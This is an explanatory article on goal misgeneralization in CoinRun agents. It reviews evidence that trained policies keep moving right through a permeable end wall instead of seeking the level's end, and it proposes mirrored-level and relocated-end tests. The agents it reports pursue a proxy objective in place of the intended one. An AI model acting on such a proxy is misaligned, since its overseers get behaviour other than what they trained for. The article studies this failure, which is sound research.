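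The repaired rule still fails on some layouts. If the step in level B is moved from tile 2 to tile 3, the character lands on tile 5 instead of tile 4. It is then right at the edge of the pit, where line 4 takes effect too late, and its next jump ends on the saw again. A fifth line could fix this by making the character back up one tile before jumping, but other layouts would need a sixth and a seventh. Moving enemies would require even more lines, because an enemy walking towards the character may have reached the landing tile by the time the character comes down.

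Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, met the same difficulty in the real game. They simplified CoinRun until lava was the only hazard and trained agents on between 10 and 200 levels. Even agents that did perfectly on a small training set could die often on new levels. The researchers suspect this is because an agent jumps a few steps before it falls in the lava and can't avoid it once in the air. They also tried to predict deaths from how high five agents' reward estimates were and how much those estimates differed. Predicting a death one step ahead was much easier than ten steps ahead.

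A good policy must therefore respond to where a jump will end as well as to what is directly in front of the character. This requires looking ahead only to the next landing or two, and the relevant tiles are often all in one picture. A function from pictures to actions can handle them without representing anything beyond that picture, so this looking ahead need not be a sign of planning, although a defender of the end-seeking description might take it as one.

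Even if a rule that completes 98% of levels would need many lines, an end-seeking agent would need those lines too, because the goal of reaching the wall doesn't determine when to jump over a saw. The defender therefore couldn't use the rule's length to argue that "it is trying to get to the end" is the simpler account.

Completed levels are strong evidence against a blind policy. If a blind policy completes 50% of levels and a sighted agent completes 98%, ten completed levels in a row multiply the odds that the agent is sighted rather than blind by (0.98/0.5)^10, or more than 800. But they don't distinguish an agent that seeks the end of the level from one that follows a rule to move right and plays equally well.

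### A scripted player in Sonic

The worked example uses invented levels, but a similar game provides a measured comparison. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark built from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the character also moves from left to right past hazards. One of its baselines was a script called JERK ("Just Enough Retained Knowledge"), which ignores the screen completely.

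JERK does more than follow a rule to run right. It presses right for 100 time steps, with occasional bursts of jumping. If its score has not risen during those steps, it goes left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then tries right again. It also stores the sequence of button presses that took it furthest in each attempt. As it uses up its million steps on each level, it replays the best sequence in a growing share of its attempts.

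A player that reaches the end of a Sonic level earns 9,000 points for distance and up to 1,000 for speed. Over the 11 test levels, JERK, a script that doesn't see the screen, averaged 1,904. PPO, which sees the screen, averaged 1,489 when it learned each test level from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on the 47 other levels. Human players averaged 7,438. Nichol and colleagues attribute JERK's lead over PPO trained from scratch to the script's perfect memory and tailored way of exploring.

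These scores average over a whole period of learning and mainly reward distance, so they can't be compared directly with CoinRun's completion rates. It is more useful to compare the obstacles that stop the script. JERK covers roughly a fifth of an average Sonic level, because Sonic levels contain doors that open only after a jump on a button, and stretches where the way forward runs backwards. On one route that Nichol and colleagues trace, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds going left and then making up the lost ground. Getting through such a level is some evidence that an agent has more than a habit of going right. CoinRun's generator leaves out stretches that run backwards, and a blind policy finishes half of its levels. Because the levels make it easy for a rightward habit to succeed, success on them is weak evidence about what the agent is pursuing.

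### Obstacle detectors in a trained network

So far the rule is only a possible mechanism. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for the actual mechanism in a network trained on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The network had no memory and failed about one level in 200. The team recorded the activity of its hidden layers on a few thousand images and reduced it to a small number of components. For each component, they looked at the image patches that produced the strongest response and traced its contribution to the critic's estimate of future reward.

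In the third of the five convolutional layers, many components responded to recognisable objects, including saws, coins, steps, the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes. Separate components responded to enemies moving left and enemies moving right. An agent following a rule to move right would need this distinction to time its jumps. Hilton and colleagues found such clear components mainly in this layer.

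To check that the network used these components, the researchers edited its weights to block the signal to later layers from one component at a time. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character.

| Network | Levels failed on a saw | Levels failed on a left-moving enemy | Levels failed on a right-moving enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
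| Saw component removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Without the saw component, the agent hit saws about 34 times as often but dealt with enemies as well as before. Removing the component for left-moving enemies also somewhat increased deaths from right-moving ones, and Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction.

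The edit only partly blinded the agent to saws. When the team made saws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed on a saw in 32.20% of levels. The edit raised the failure rate by only about two-fifths as much, so the network must have other ways to detect saws. The invisible-saw test also shows how forgiving the game is, since the agent still completed about two-thirds of levels without being able to see one kind of lethal obstacle.

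These results fit a policy built from separate reactions, where removing one leaves the rest working. They fit an end-seeking policy equally well, because an agent that is trying to reach the wall but can't see saws will also run into them. The detectors explain how the agent gets past obstacles in new arrangements, but not where it is trying to go. The network also has a component for long walls that face left, like the one at the end of a level. An end-seeking agent would need one, but so would any agent that has to recognise a wall in its way. The team's attribution maps also trace the components' effect on the critic, which does not choose the actions.

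Hilton and colleagues also examined individual failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it while the character was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and by the time the saw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform where the character was about to land dropped below the edge of the picture, and the agent stopped short of it. Both deaths happened because the agent has no memory. They suggest that even a manoeuvre that looks planned, such as a long jump to a chosen platform, depends on the platform staying in the picture.

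The same work connects detectors with performance on new levels. The team trained more networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's components responded consistently to the same sensible objects. On average, they judged that 20% of components did so with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The share of held-out levels completed rose from about 63% to 99.3% over the same range. In the network trained on 100 levels, the components responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, and the critic's estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. Hilton and colleagues treat the trend as illustrative because the judgements were subjective and the judges were not fully blind to the number of levels.

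Their explanation is that the generator randomises where objects go, so training favours detectors that work wherever an object appears. An unfamiliar level is then a new arrangement of objects the network already recognises. The same reasoning implies that training doesn't prepare the agent for an end that lies in a different direction, because the generator never changes that direction.

### A game in which the agent must turn back

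Training can also produce agents that change direction when they need to. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained such agents on CoinRun-Platforms, their larger variant of CoinRun with scattered coins and moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The episode ends when the agent collects every coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

Each coin is worth 1 point and collecting all of them adds 9 more, so an agent that misses one coin in a level with 11 scores 10 out of a possible 20. An agent that only moves right will pass some coins on platforms above or below its path and never come back for them. To score well, an agent has to go left when the remaining coins are on the left. It also has to keep track of where it has been, because the picture shows only the area around the character. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues therefore gave these agents a recurrent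 layer.

The agents took much longer to learn. After 2 billion steps with unlimited training levels, they averaged 15.9 points on held-out levels. Training levelled off only after about 6 billion steps, at a mean of 20 points. The developers describe the resulting agent as reasonably near optimal and robustly able to explore. Agents with only 100 training levels averaged 14.04 points on those levels and 2.22 on new ones, so in this game too, agents needed varied training levels to do well on new ones.

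A high score in CoinRun-Platforms is better evidence of flexible pursuit than a high score in CoinRun. The coins may lie in any direction, so an agent with a fixed preference for one side will not do well, and an observer can check whether the agent's direction changes with the coins' position. A high score still does not prove that the agent has a general aim. Training rewarded these agents for turning back, and they may do so through many learned reactions, aided by memory. But their behaviour at least depends on where the coins are. The argument from obstacle-clearing requires this dependence, which cannot be observed in ordinary CoinRun levels.

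The CoinRun-Platforms result doesn't apply to the agents that ran past relocated coins, because those agents had a different network and trained on levels where turning back for the target never helped. Their success on new levels rules out a memorised route and a blind habit of pressing right, and it shows that they can adjust their jumps to what is in the picture. All three descriptions are consistent with that. To tell the descriptions apart, an experimenter has to change the end of the level, and the smallest such change is to leave the wall in place but let the agent walk through it.

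## Letting the agent walk through the end wall

If the character can pass through the end wall, an agent that seeks the end of the level should stay at the wall or come back to it, while an agent that fits either rightward description should keep moving right.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of the study that moved the coin, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) suggested that training might favour running to the end because the behaviour is simple in terms of actions: "simply move as far right as possible". The version published in 2022 adds an experiment that bears on this guess. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and let a trained agent play. This appears to be the only published test designed to tell whether agents seek the end of the level or follow a rule to move right.

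### What the agent did

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it kept moving right and went through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues "move right" rather than "move to the wall".

They illustrate a typical episode with pictures from the run and the critic's estimate at each time step. The estimate peaks at around step 35, when the character is just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The coin is presumably somewhere else or missing, because touching it would end the episode. The character continues through the wall to places where the estimate is lower.

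The agent went through the wall on all 114 runs, but it might not do so every time. If the runs are independent and the agent has the same chance *p* of going through on each, the chance that it goes through on all 114 is *p*^114. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/114), or about 0.974, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is about 97.4%.

That bound applies only to the agent or agents that made the runs. Langosco and colleagues do not report how many they tested, and they write of "the agent" in the singular. If there was only one, the 114 runs measure its behaviour precisely but give hardly any information about how often training produces agents like it. If ten separately trained agents had all gone through the wall, the same calculation would put the share of such agents at no less than 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. With one agent, the bound is 5%. The relocated-coin experiments found the same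 general behaviour across random seeds, so there is no particular reason to think this agent was unusual. But those experiments had solid walls, and agents that behave alike in front of a solid wall could still behave differently beyond a permeable one.

The count also omits runs in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching the wall, and the paper does not report how many there were. Leaving out such capability failures is sensible.

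### What raises the critic's estimate

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They therefore expected an agent consistent with its critic to stay at the wall.

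Any good critic's estimate should rise as the character gets closer to the coin and has fewer hazards left to pass, so a high estimate at the end is not surprising in itself. *Understanding RL Vision* points out that when the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the critic estimates the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time it will take. If the character is 300 steps from the coin and has a 10% chance of dying on the way, an accurate estimate is about 0.9 × 0.999^300, or 67% of the full reward. Right beside the coin, it is close to 100%.

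The images without a coin are more informative. When the character stands at the wall, the coin is somewhere behind the character. Since the policy ignores coins, there is almost no reward to come, and an accurate estimate would be near zero, but the critic's estimate stays high. The critic has learned something that accompanied the reward in training but no longer predicts it once the coin has moved.

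The comparison could easily have missed an effect of the coin of one or two percentage points, but probably not one of ten. Langosco and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much an average varies. If the 950 images divide evenly among three stages and two conditions, each average comes from about 158 images. If estimates within each group also have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error on a difference between two averages is about 2.2 points. Both the group sizes and the standard deviation are assumptions.

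An effect of about that smaller size appeared in another network. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* once passed a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. The network misidentified the shape as a coin, and the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one time step. That agent trained on the original version of the game and for ten times as long as the one Langosco and colleagues studied, so its critic may have responded more to coins. It is also possible that a coin raises the estimate only when it is next to a wall.

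### What the attribution maps can show

Several things appear only at the end of a level, so the averages can't show which one causes the high estimate. Langosco and colleagues therefore made attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influence an output of the network. For each pixel, they calculated the gradient of the critic's estimate, which is how fast the estimate changes as the pixel's value changes. They averaged the gradient over the three colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value, and blurred the result. Blue shading marks a positive influence on the estimate and red a negative one.

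The end wall had a large attribution on both training and test levels. The coin, enemies and saws sometimes did too. The researchers rely only on the size of an attribution because its sign is often hard to interpret. For example, a saw may appear to have a positive influence. They say the maps alone suggest that the wall matters more than the coin, though the coin may still matter somewhat.

*Understanding RL Vision* gives a toy example of how an attribution can have a misleading sign. Suppose the estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. As long as the coin and wall always appear together, the total is the same, so training does little to favor either arrangement. In the second, the wall would have a negative attribution even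 though the estimate always rises when the wall appears.

The example also shows that the size is hard to interpret. The coin would look as important as the wall in the first arrangement and three times as important in the second, although both critics give the same estimates throughout training. Removing the coin would distinguish them, because the estimate would drop by 1 point in the first arrangement and 3 in the second. If the network added 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin, removing the coin would not change the estimate. The comparison of images with and without a coin fits this last arrangement best, so it is better evidence than the maps that the critic makes little use of the coin.

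The maps are also limited because a gradient measures only the effect of a small change to the picture. When the estimate is close to its maximum, dimming the wall a little may hardly change it, even if removing the wall would change it a great deal. *Understanding RL Vision* used integrated gradients to deal with this. The method scales the activity of a hidden layer up from zero to its actual level, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the activity. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when the layer's activity is zero.

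The blur will also mix some of the coin's attribution with the wall's in training levels, where the coin is right beside the wall. It works over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels in a picture 64 pixels wide, and with the settings that Langosco and colleagues list, it weights all the pixels in a block nearly equally. The maps from test levels separate the coin and the wall better because the coin lies further away.

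### How the policy and the critic can disagree

The critic's estimate is highest beside the wall, but the policy moves the character away from the wall. The critic and policy share most of their network, and PPO uses the critic's estimates to train the policy. They can still differ in this way because an accurate critic and an effective policy require different information from the same picture.

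In training, little time and few hazards remain once the end wall is visible, so the critic's value estimate should go up. The best action doesn't change, because the coin is still to the right. Detecting the wall therefore makes the critic more accurate but hardly improves the policy. The policy and the critic also have separate layers after the shared ones, which can weight the same feature differently.

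In an invented example, the shared part of the network could output a number *w*, which is 1 when the end wall is in view and 0 otherwise. The critic might estimate the share of the full reward as 0.85 + 0.14*w*. The policy might give the action "right" a score of 3 + 0*w*, well above the other actions' scores. Both functions work well on every training level. Both also receive *w*, but only the critic's output depends on it. The example leaves out obstacles, which the policy does have to respond to.

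PPO would correct the disagreement only if it affected the results of training. PPO makes an action more or less likely according to δ, the reward plus 0.999 times the next estimate, minus the current one. If the estimate is 0.99 beside the wall and 0.60 just beyond it, stepping through the wall gives δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.60 − 0.99, or about −0.39. If this happened during training, PPO would tend to make pressing right at the wall less likely. But the agent never steps through the wall in training, because the walls there are solid and the episode ends at the coin.

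Further training with permeable walls would not necessarily teach the agent to stay at the wall either. If there were no coin there, waiting at the wall would earn no reward, and the critic's value estimate for it would gradually fall.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2021) reports that optimising the policy and optimising the critic can interfere with each other when the two share parameters, and that this can reduce performance. Its method trains them in alternating phases to reduce the interference while keeping a shared representation. It would be useful to repeat the permeable-wall test with agents whose policy and critic share no parameters. If the policy and critic still disagreed, the different demands of their tasks would be enough to explain it.

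Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, meaning that each part tends to learn something different when the training data allow several possibilities. They call the policy's objective "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy," since moving right stands in for the wall, which stands in for the coin. The policy could have learned to go right on the long stretches before the wall comes into view, although the phrase suggests that it learned this from the wall.

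The paper also warns that a policy can misgeneralize even when the critic has learned the true value of every situation. Conversely, if the critic in CoinRun gives the wall a high value, that is not evidence that the agent seeks the wall.

### Whether an end-seeking agent could also have gone through

Langosco and colleagues' inference depends on what an end-seeking agent would do at a wall it can pass through. The agent's policy has no memory, so if the permeable wall looks like an ordinary one, the agent receives the same kind of images until contact as it would in front of a solid wall, and its action probabilities are the same. Going through therefore shows at least that the agent presses right at the wall. The agent that jumped at a solid wall with the coin behind it may also have been pressing right, though a solid wall makes it hard to tell a jump to the right from a jump straight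 up.

Training never rewarded stopping beside the wall, so even a policy that used the wall to steer from a distance could keep moving into it at close range.

The agent's failure to come back is more telling. Once the character has passed through, the wall should be in view on its left, and an end-seeking agent should turn round. But it can do so only if the network recognises the wall's right-hand face, which is the side visible from beyond it. *Understanding RL Vision* lists 16 components for one layer of its network. One responds to long walls that face left and another to short ones, but none is labelled as responding to walls that face right.

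The end wall is also now in the left half of the picture. It should never have appeared there in training, because the character is always in the centre and was always to the left of the wall. Hilton and colleagues found that their coin component responded weakly in the left half, which they attribute to coins never appearing there. A convolutional filter can detect a wall anywhere, but the later layers of such a network have separate weights for different positions, and the weights for the left half were trained without examples of an end wall.

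The drop in the critic's estimate after the wall fits this possibility. The estimate may be lower there because the network no longer recognises the end of the level once it is behind the character. An agent that would go to the end wherever it recognised it could then keep running right.

Let *q* be the probability that an end-seeking agent with this training would go through the wall and not return. A rightward agent almost always would, so the result multiplies the odds in favour of the rightward descriptions by about 1/*q*. That factor is 100 if *q* is 1%, but only 2 if *q* is 50%. It applies once, rather than once for each of the 114 runs, because the runs all come from one agent, or a few agents, with the same training, and a network that can't recognise the wall from behind in one run will probably fail to in the others. The repeated runs make it more certain that the agent behaves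 this way, but they don't reduce *q*.

Passing through the wall may also present the network with pictures unlike any in training, such as the character overlapping the wall for a few steps or a gap where there has always been a wall. Langosco and colleagues do not describe how they drew the wall, so it is unclear how unusual these pictures were. When the network detects nothing familiar, its output may depend largely on built-in constants, which probably favour right because right was usually the best action in training. Moving right in that case would be good evidence for a rightward default, but the agent could have that default and still tend to approach the end when the network recognises it.

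### Where the level ends once the wall is open

The wall marked the end of the level only because nothing could get past it. The paper does not report what lies beyond the wall, how far the agent goes, or what it does when it can go no further. If the edge of the map stops the agent a few tiles past the wall, an agent that heads for the furthest boundary would also go through the wall all 114 times.

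This discussion has defined the end of the level as the place beside the tall wall, and the result counts against the claim that agents seek that place. It counts less against the claim that they seek the last place the character can reach. On that reading, the space beyond the wall is part of the level, and an agent seeking the end should go into it. The published result can't distinguish this reading from a preference for moving right.

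The reported test can't distinguish between the two rightward descriptions either, because going left first would never have taken the agent further right.

### A sharper version of the test

The smallest useful change would be to add a long stretch of open ground beyond the permeable wall, with the edge of the map well out of view. The ground to the right could have the usual mild obstacles, while the way back to the wall would be flat and safe. An agent that seeks the wall could then return to it easily and would have no second boundary to head for.

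The experimenter should record the policy's probability of pressing left at each step while the wall is still in view. This is more sensitive than waiting for the character to walk back, because the agent might start to press left more often but not enough to turn round. The experimenter should also run the agent over the same ground with no wall behind the character. If the probability is 5% without the wall and 60% with it, the wall is attracting the agent. If it is 5% in both cases, the agent either isn't seeking the wall or doesn't recognise it from that side.

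The experimenter could partly separate these explanations by checking whether the hidden-layer components that respond to the wall as the character approaches still respond once the character has passed it. If they do and the agent still goes right, a failure to recognize the wall is a less likely explanation, though later layers might still ignore a wall on the left. If they stop responding, the agent's failure to return is only weak evidence about what it seeks.

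Another test could place the same permeable wall halfway along an otherwise ordinary level. If the critic's estimate peaked there and then fell, it would be responding to the wall itself, since half the level would still lie ahead. If the estimate peaked only near the usual end, other features of that area would have to be involved. Either result, combined with the attribution maps, would clarify what the critic has learned, though not what the policy seeks.

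The test could also compare the two rightward descriptions if the open ground led to a barrier too high to jump, with steps that start to the left and rise over it, all visible in one picture. Only a rightward maximiser should go back to the steps, provided they start too far away for the agent to reach them just by backing up before a jump.

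## Playing mirror-image levels

A mirror-image level requires the agent to play leftwards from the first step, whereas a permeable wall only tests whether it stops or turns back. The experimenter reflects the whole level, so the character starts on the far right, the coin and the end wall are on the far left, and every saw, chasm and crate is reflected too. The controls stay the same, so pressing left still moves the character left on the screen.

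A short search found no published test of a trained agent on left-right flipped levels of CoinRun or any other Procgen game. The closest experiment is in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which trained agents on ordinary Atari frames and tested them on horizontally flipped frames with the actions relabelled to match. One of the games was Breakout, where ordinary play gives an agent practice at moving both left and right, which a CoinRun agent doesn't get.

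### Building the levels and checking them

The same flipping and relabelling works for CoinRun without changing the level generator. The experimenter runs an ordinary level, mirrors each frame before the network receives it, and swaps left and right in the network's chosen action before passing it to the game. If the agent presses left, the game moves the character right, and the mirrored frame shows it moving left.

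Procgen games have 15 actions, and Keshari found that nine of them have distinct effects in CoinRun. Left and right have to be swapped in the diagonal moves as well as the plain ones, so that jumping left becomes jumping right, while the other actions stay the same. In the 2018 version of the game, the velocity squares in the corner of the picture should stay where they are, but with the sign of the horizontal velocity reversed.

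The experimenter can check the set-up by reflecting the mirrored game's pictures back and swapping the actions again. With the same levels and random draws, the agent should then get exactly its original score in every episode. Any difference means there is a mistake in the set-up, such as an obstacle one tile out of place. This check can miss some errors, because a swap that did nothing would also cancel itself out when applied twice. A scripted player can be used to catch that error. The script that Armstrong and colleagues used as a baseline presses only right-hand actions, and a version with left-hand actions should score exactly as well on mirrored levels as the original does on ordinary ones.

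Each run then has one of four outcomes:

- The agent reaches the left end.
- It keeps pressing right and stays near the start.
- It dies.
- It wanders until the time limit without favouring either side.

Reaching the left end of mirrored levels means little unless the agent does it more often than a random policy would. A policy that picks all actions with equal probability has no preference for either side, so it should complete as many mirrored levels as ordinary ones. It completed about 30% of Keshari's easy levels. With 200 mirrored levels, the standard error around 30% is about 3.2 percentage points, so a 35% completion rate could be due to random movement, but an 80% rate clearly could not.

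### The condition for indifference to side

Let *x* be a picture and *M*(*x*) its mirror image. Let policy(*x*) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the actions, and let *S* swap the probabilities of left-hand actions with those of their right-hand counterparts. An agent is indifferent to side if, for every picture,

policy(*M*(*x*)) = *S*(policy(*x*)).

*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) builds this kind of condition into the network itself by pairing a transformation of the state with a change of action. In one of its examples, CartPole, the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the reflection reverses the signs of all positions and velocities.

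Suppose the agent gives right-hand actions 90% of its probability in an ordinary picture, left-hand actions 4% and the others 6%. In the mirror image, an indifferent agent gives left-hand actions 90%. An agent following the rightward rule still gives most of its probability to right-hand actions, though the exact figure may change because that side now has different obstacles. The test should sum the probabilities of all right-hand actions, since a policy can divide its probability among several buttons with the same effect. Keshari found that such division accounted for 59% of the apparent randomness in weakly trained CoinRun policies.

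This comparison doesn't require playing a level. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) made a similar comparison using 500 random CartPole states and their reflections. It defined a policy as symmetric in the states where it selects the same action for the state and its reflection. In CoinRun, identical actions would suggest the rightward rule, so left and right must be swapped in one of the two actions before they are compared.

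Reflecting pictures recorded in ordinary runs also covers more of the level than playing a mirrored run. An agent that always presses right never leaves the start of a mirrored level, so we see only its response to the opening scene. The reflected pictures show how it would respond anywhere in the level, including beside the end wall.

### Unpractised leftward movement

An agent may fail to reach the left end of a level because it can't play leftwards. This problem affects every test that requires moving left, whether the experimenter mirrors the level, puts the end on the left or places the character past its target.

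In training, the agent learns to time its jumps based on the next hazard on its right. PPO improves only the actions the agent tries in the situations it meets. The agent may have often retreated a short way from enemies, but it has probably never jumped left across a chasm and then cleared the saw beyond it.

Convolutional filters can recognise an object that has moved across the picture, but they don't automatically recognise its mirror image. For example, a filter that subtracts the left of two neighbouring pixels from the right gives 1 on a dark pixel followed by a light one, (0, 1), and −1 on the mirror image, (1, 0). Most such networks then replace the −1 with zero. A detector built from filters like this may not respond at all to a reflected wall or crate, unless training has also produced a detector for the reflected version.

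The experimenter can mirror levels that have no hazards or steps, so that the agent only has to walk left to reach the end. If it still presses right, poor jumping can't be the reason, but it may be failing to recognise the reflected scene.

### How much each outcome would show

Because of this difficulty, the outcomes are unequal as evidence. The probabilities below are invented, but their pattern follows from the argument above.

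| Outcome on mirrored levels | Probability under the rightward rule | Probability if indifferent to side | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays competently to the left end | 1% | 30% | 30 to 1 for indifference |
| Keeps pressing right | 59% | 20% | About 3 to 1 for the rule |
| Dies or wanders | 40% | 50% | 5 to 4 for indifference |

Competent leftward play would be strong evidence against the rightward rule, because a rule to press right could almost never produce it. It would be equally strong evidence against the idea that the agent tries to get as far right as possible, because the character starts at the rightmost point of a mirrored level and would gain nothing by leaving.

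Steadily pressing right would support the rule, but less strongly. An agent that met the condition in every picture could never steadily press right, so the 20% applies to an agent that would meet the condition if it recognised reflected scenery. If it didn't recognise the scenery, it might press right by default, as it might have done beyond the permeable wall.

The result would count even less against end-seeking. The end is out of view at the start of a mirrored level, so an end-seeking agent without memory should press right too. Reflected pictures that contain the end wall are more useful. If the agent favours left in these but right in all the others, it is responding to the wall as a place to go.

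Dying or wandering would be only weak evidence for either explanation, but the experimenter can learn more from the deaths by recording where they happen. All the fixed hazards in a mirrored level lie to the left of the start, so an agent that dies on a saw ten tiles away must have travelled left to reach it. If trained agents get much further left before dying than a random policy does, they probably have some tendency to go left but lack the skill to survive the hazards.

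### The wall behind the start

Mirroring a level may also put a wall that looks like the end wall beside the start. If a tall wall closes the left edge of an ordinary level, it faces right, but in the mirrored level it stands just to the right of the character and faces left. Langosco and colleagues describe the end wall in training as tall and left-facing, so the two walls could look the same. An end-seeking agent might then stay at the start because it appears to have reached the end, while an agent that follows a rule to move right would stay there because the wall blocks it.

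An experimenter can check for a wall at the start by inspecting the game's code or the opening pictures of a few levels. The critic's estimate is normally highest beside the end wall, so an unusually high estimate in the first picture of a mirrored level would suggest that the critic responds to the starting wall as if it were the end wall. It would not show whether the policy does the same.

The experimenter can fix this by adding enough flat ground behind the start to keep the wall out of view at first, and by scoring the agent's direction only until the wall appears. The added ground changes the opening scene, so the experimenter should also add it to ordinary levels and confirm that the agent still plays them normally.

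### What flipped training pictures teach

Several researchers have added flipped pictures to an agent's training, but this doesn't give the agent practice at playing mirror-image levels if the actions are left unchanged. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, altered training pictures in various ways to help agents cope with new levels. Their flipping code flips a picture left to right with probability one half and leaves the actions unchanged. If the agent pressed right in an ordinary picture and did well, training on the flipped version makes it more likely to press right there too.

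Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that flipping a picture reverses the rewards for left and right actions. Their own method adds a penalty for responding differently to the original and altered pictures. For the policy, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

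KL[policy(*x*) ‖ policy(*f*(*x*))],

where *f* is the alteration. When *f* is a flip, the penalty is zero only if policy(*M*(*x*)) = policy(*x*), with no swap. Suppose an agent presses right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time in some picture. If it is indifferent to side, its penalty on that picture is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If it presses right just as often in the flipped picture, it pays nothing. The method therefore pushes the agent towards the rightward rule. A second penalty, on the critic, makes the estimates for both pictures equal, which is correct for a mirrored level because the same reward lies equally far away.

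The published results on CoinRun show only that flipping was not the most useful alteration. Raileanu and colleagues tried eight alterations on each Procgen game, training on 200 easy levels. The best for CoinRun was random convolution, which passes the picture through a layer of random filters and mainly changes its colours. Flipping came first only in BossFight. Plain PPO already averaged 9.3 points on CoinRun's training levels, so no alteration could raise the score much there, and their method with random convolution averaged 9.7. Their breakdown by game gives scores only for the best alteration, so it doesn't show how much flipping affected results on CoinRun.

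Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of a modified CoinRun, drawn from half of the game's visual themes, and tested them on 1,000 levels in the other themes. They found that random convolution and two other colour changes helped more than cropping the picture. They give no figure for flipping in CoinRun, but they do for three other Procgen games, averaged over three runs. With 200 training levels, flipping lowered the score from 4.3 to 3.5 in BigFish and from 6.0 to 5.4 in Jumper, and made little difference in StarPilot (20.3 and 20.7). With 100 levels, it lowered the StarPilot score from 18.0 to 13.1. That loss did not persist with more levels, though one might expect confusion between left and right to matter in StarPilot, which is a side-scrolling shooter.

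Both studies measured performance on new levels in the usual orientation, so neither shows how an agent trained on flipped pictures would play a mirrored level.

### Control agents

An agent trained on flipped images without swapping the left and right actions would still be a useful control. It would learn to press right in mirrored scenes, so its runs would show what that learned behavior looks like.

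The opposite control is an agent trained on equal numbers of ordinary and mirrored levels, with the coin always beside the end wall. If it completes nearly all held-out levels of both kinds, the mirrored levels are playable and the network can learn them. If it fails on both kinds, the network may be unable to tell from a single picture whether the end is to the left or right, and a network with memory would be a fairer control.

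A third agent should train only on mirrored levels and be tested on ordinary ones. If the original agent presses right in mirrored levels and this one presses left in ordinary levels, each has kept moving in the direction it learned in training. If only one of them does so, something about the game or the network favours one direction.

These controls show what the network can learn, but not whether the original agent could go left. Training an agent on levels where the route doubles back before ending on the right could teach it to go left, but would also discourage the rightward rule, which is one of the descriptions under test. An agent that always pressed right would get stuck on those levels and lose reward. The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on CoinRun-Platforms have the same drawback, because they learned to go left to reach coins.

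Symmetry can also come from the network's design. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (2020) describes layers that hold two sets of features and use the same weights for both, so that reflecting the picture only reflects and exchanges the sets. *Equivariant MuZero* (2023) applied a related design to Chaser, another Procgen game, but for quarter turns, which do not include mirror images. A simpler method is to average a policy with its own reflection:

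policy\*(*x*) = ½ [policy(*x*) + *S*(policy(*M*(*x*)))].

Replacing *x* with *M*(*x*) swaps the two terms and their left and right actions, so policy\* always meets the condition for indifference. A network trained in this form only on ordinary levels would play mirrored levels just as well.

It could do so without seeking the end. Such a network must give left and right the same probability when the picture is its own mirror image, so it needs some asymmetry in the scene to choose a direction. That could be the end wall, but it could equally be the way the character faces, if the game draws this. An ordinary agent that played mirrored levels well might also be relying on the way the character faces. The experimenter could test this by reflecting everything in the picture except the character.

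## Putting the end of the level on the agent's left

Reflecting a whole level reverses every obstacle as well as the end, so an agent may fail there for reasons unrelated to where it is heading. A narrower test moves only the end. The character starts in the middle of a level, with the end wall a few tiles to its left and open ground to its right. An end-seeking agent should go left, while an agent that fits either rightward description should go right.

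Two short searches found no CoinRun experiment with the end of the level on the agent's left, so it appears that nobody has published this test. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* moved the coin but kept the end on the right. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues show jumping at the right-hand wall had a coin on its left, but not the end of the level. In the permeable-wall runs, the wall was briefly on the agent's left after the agent passed through it, but the agent was already moving right by then.

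### Building the level

The experimenter picks a flat, empty stretch in the middle of an ordinary level and makes three versions of it. The end structure stands three tiles to the character's left in the left version and three tiles to the character's right in the right version. The empty version has no end structure. The ground, background, character and controls are the same in all three.

If the agent is more likely to press left in the left version than in the empty one, the structure must be the cause, because nothing else differs. A mirror-image level can't provide this comparison because it also changes the scenery, the order of the hazards and the starting side. The right version tests whether the agent still runs right from a standing start in mid-level. Because the ground is flat, the agent only needs to walk to go left, so its lack of practice at moving left matters less.

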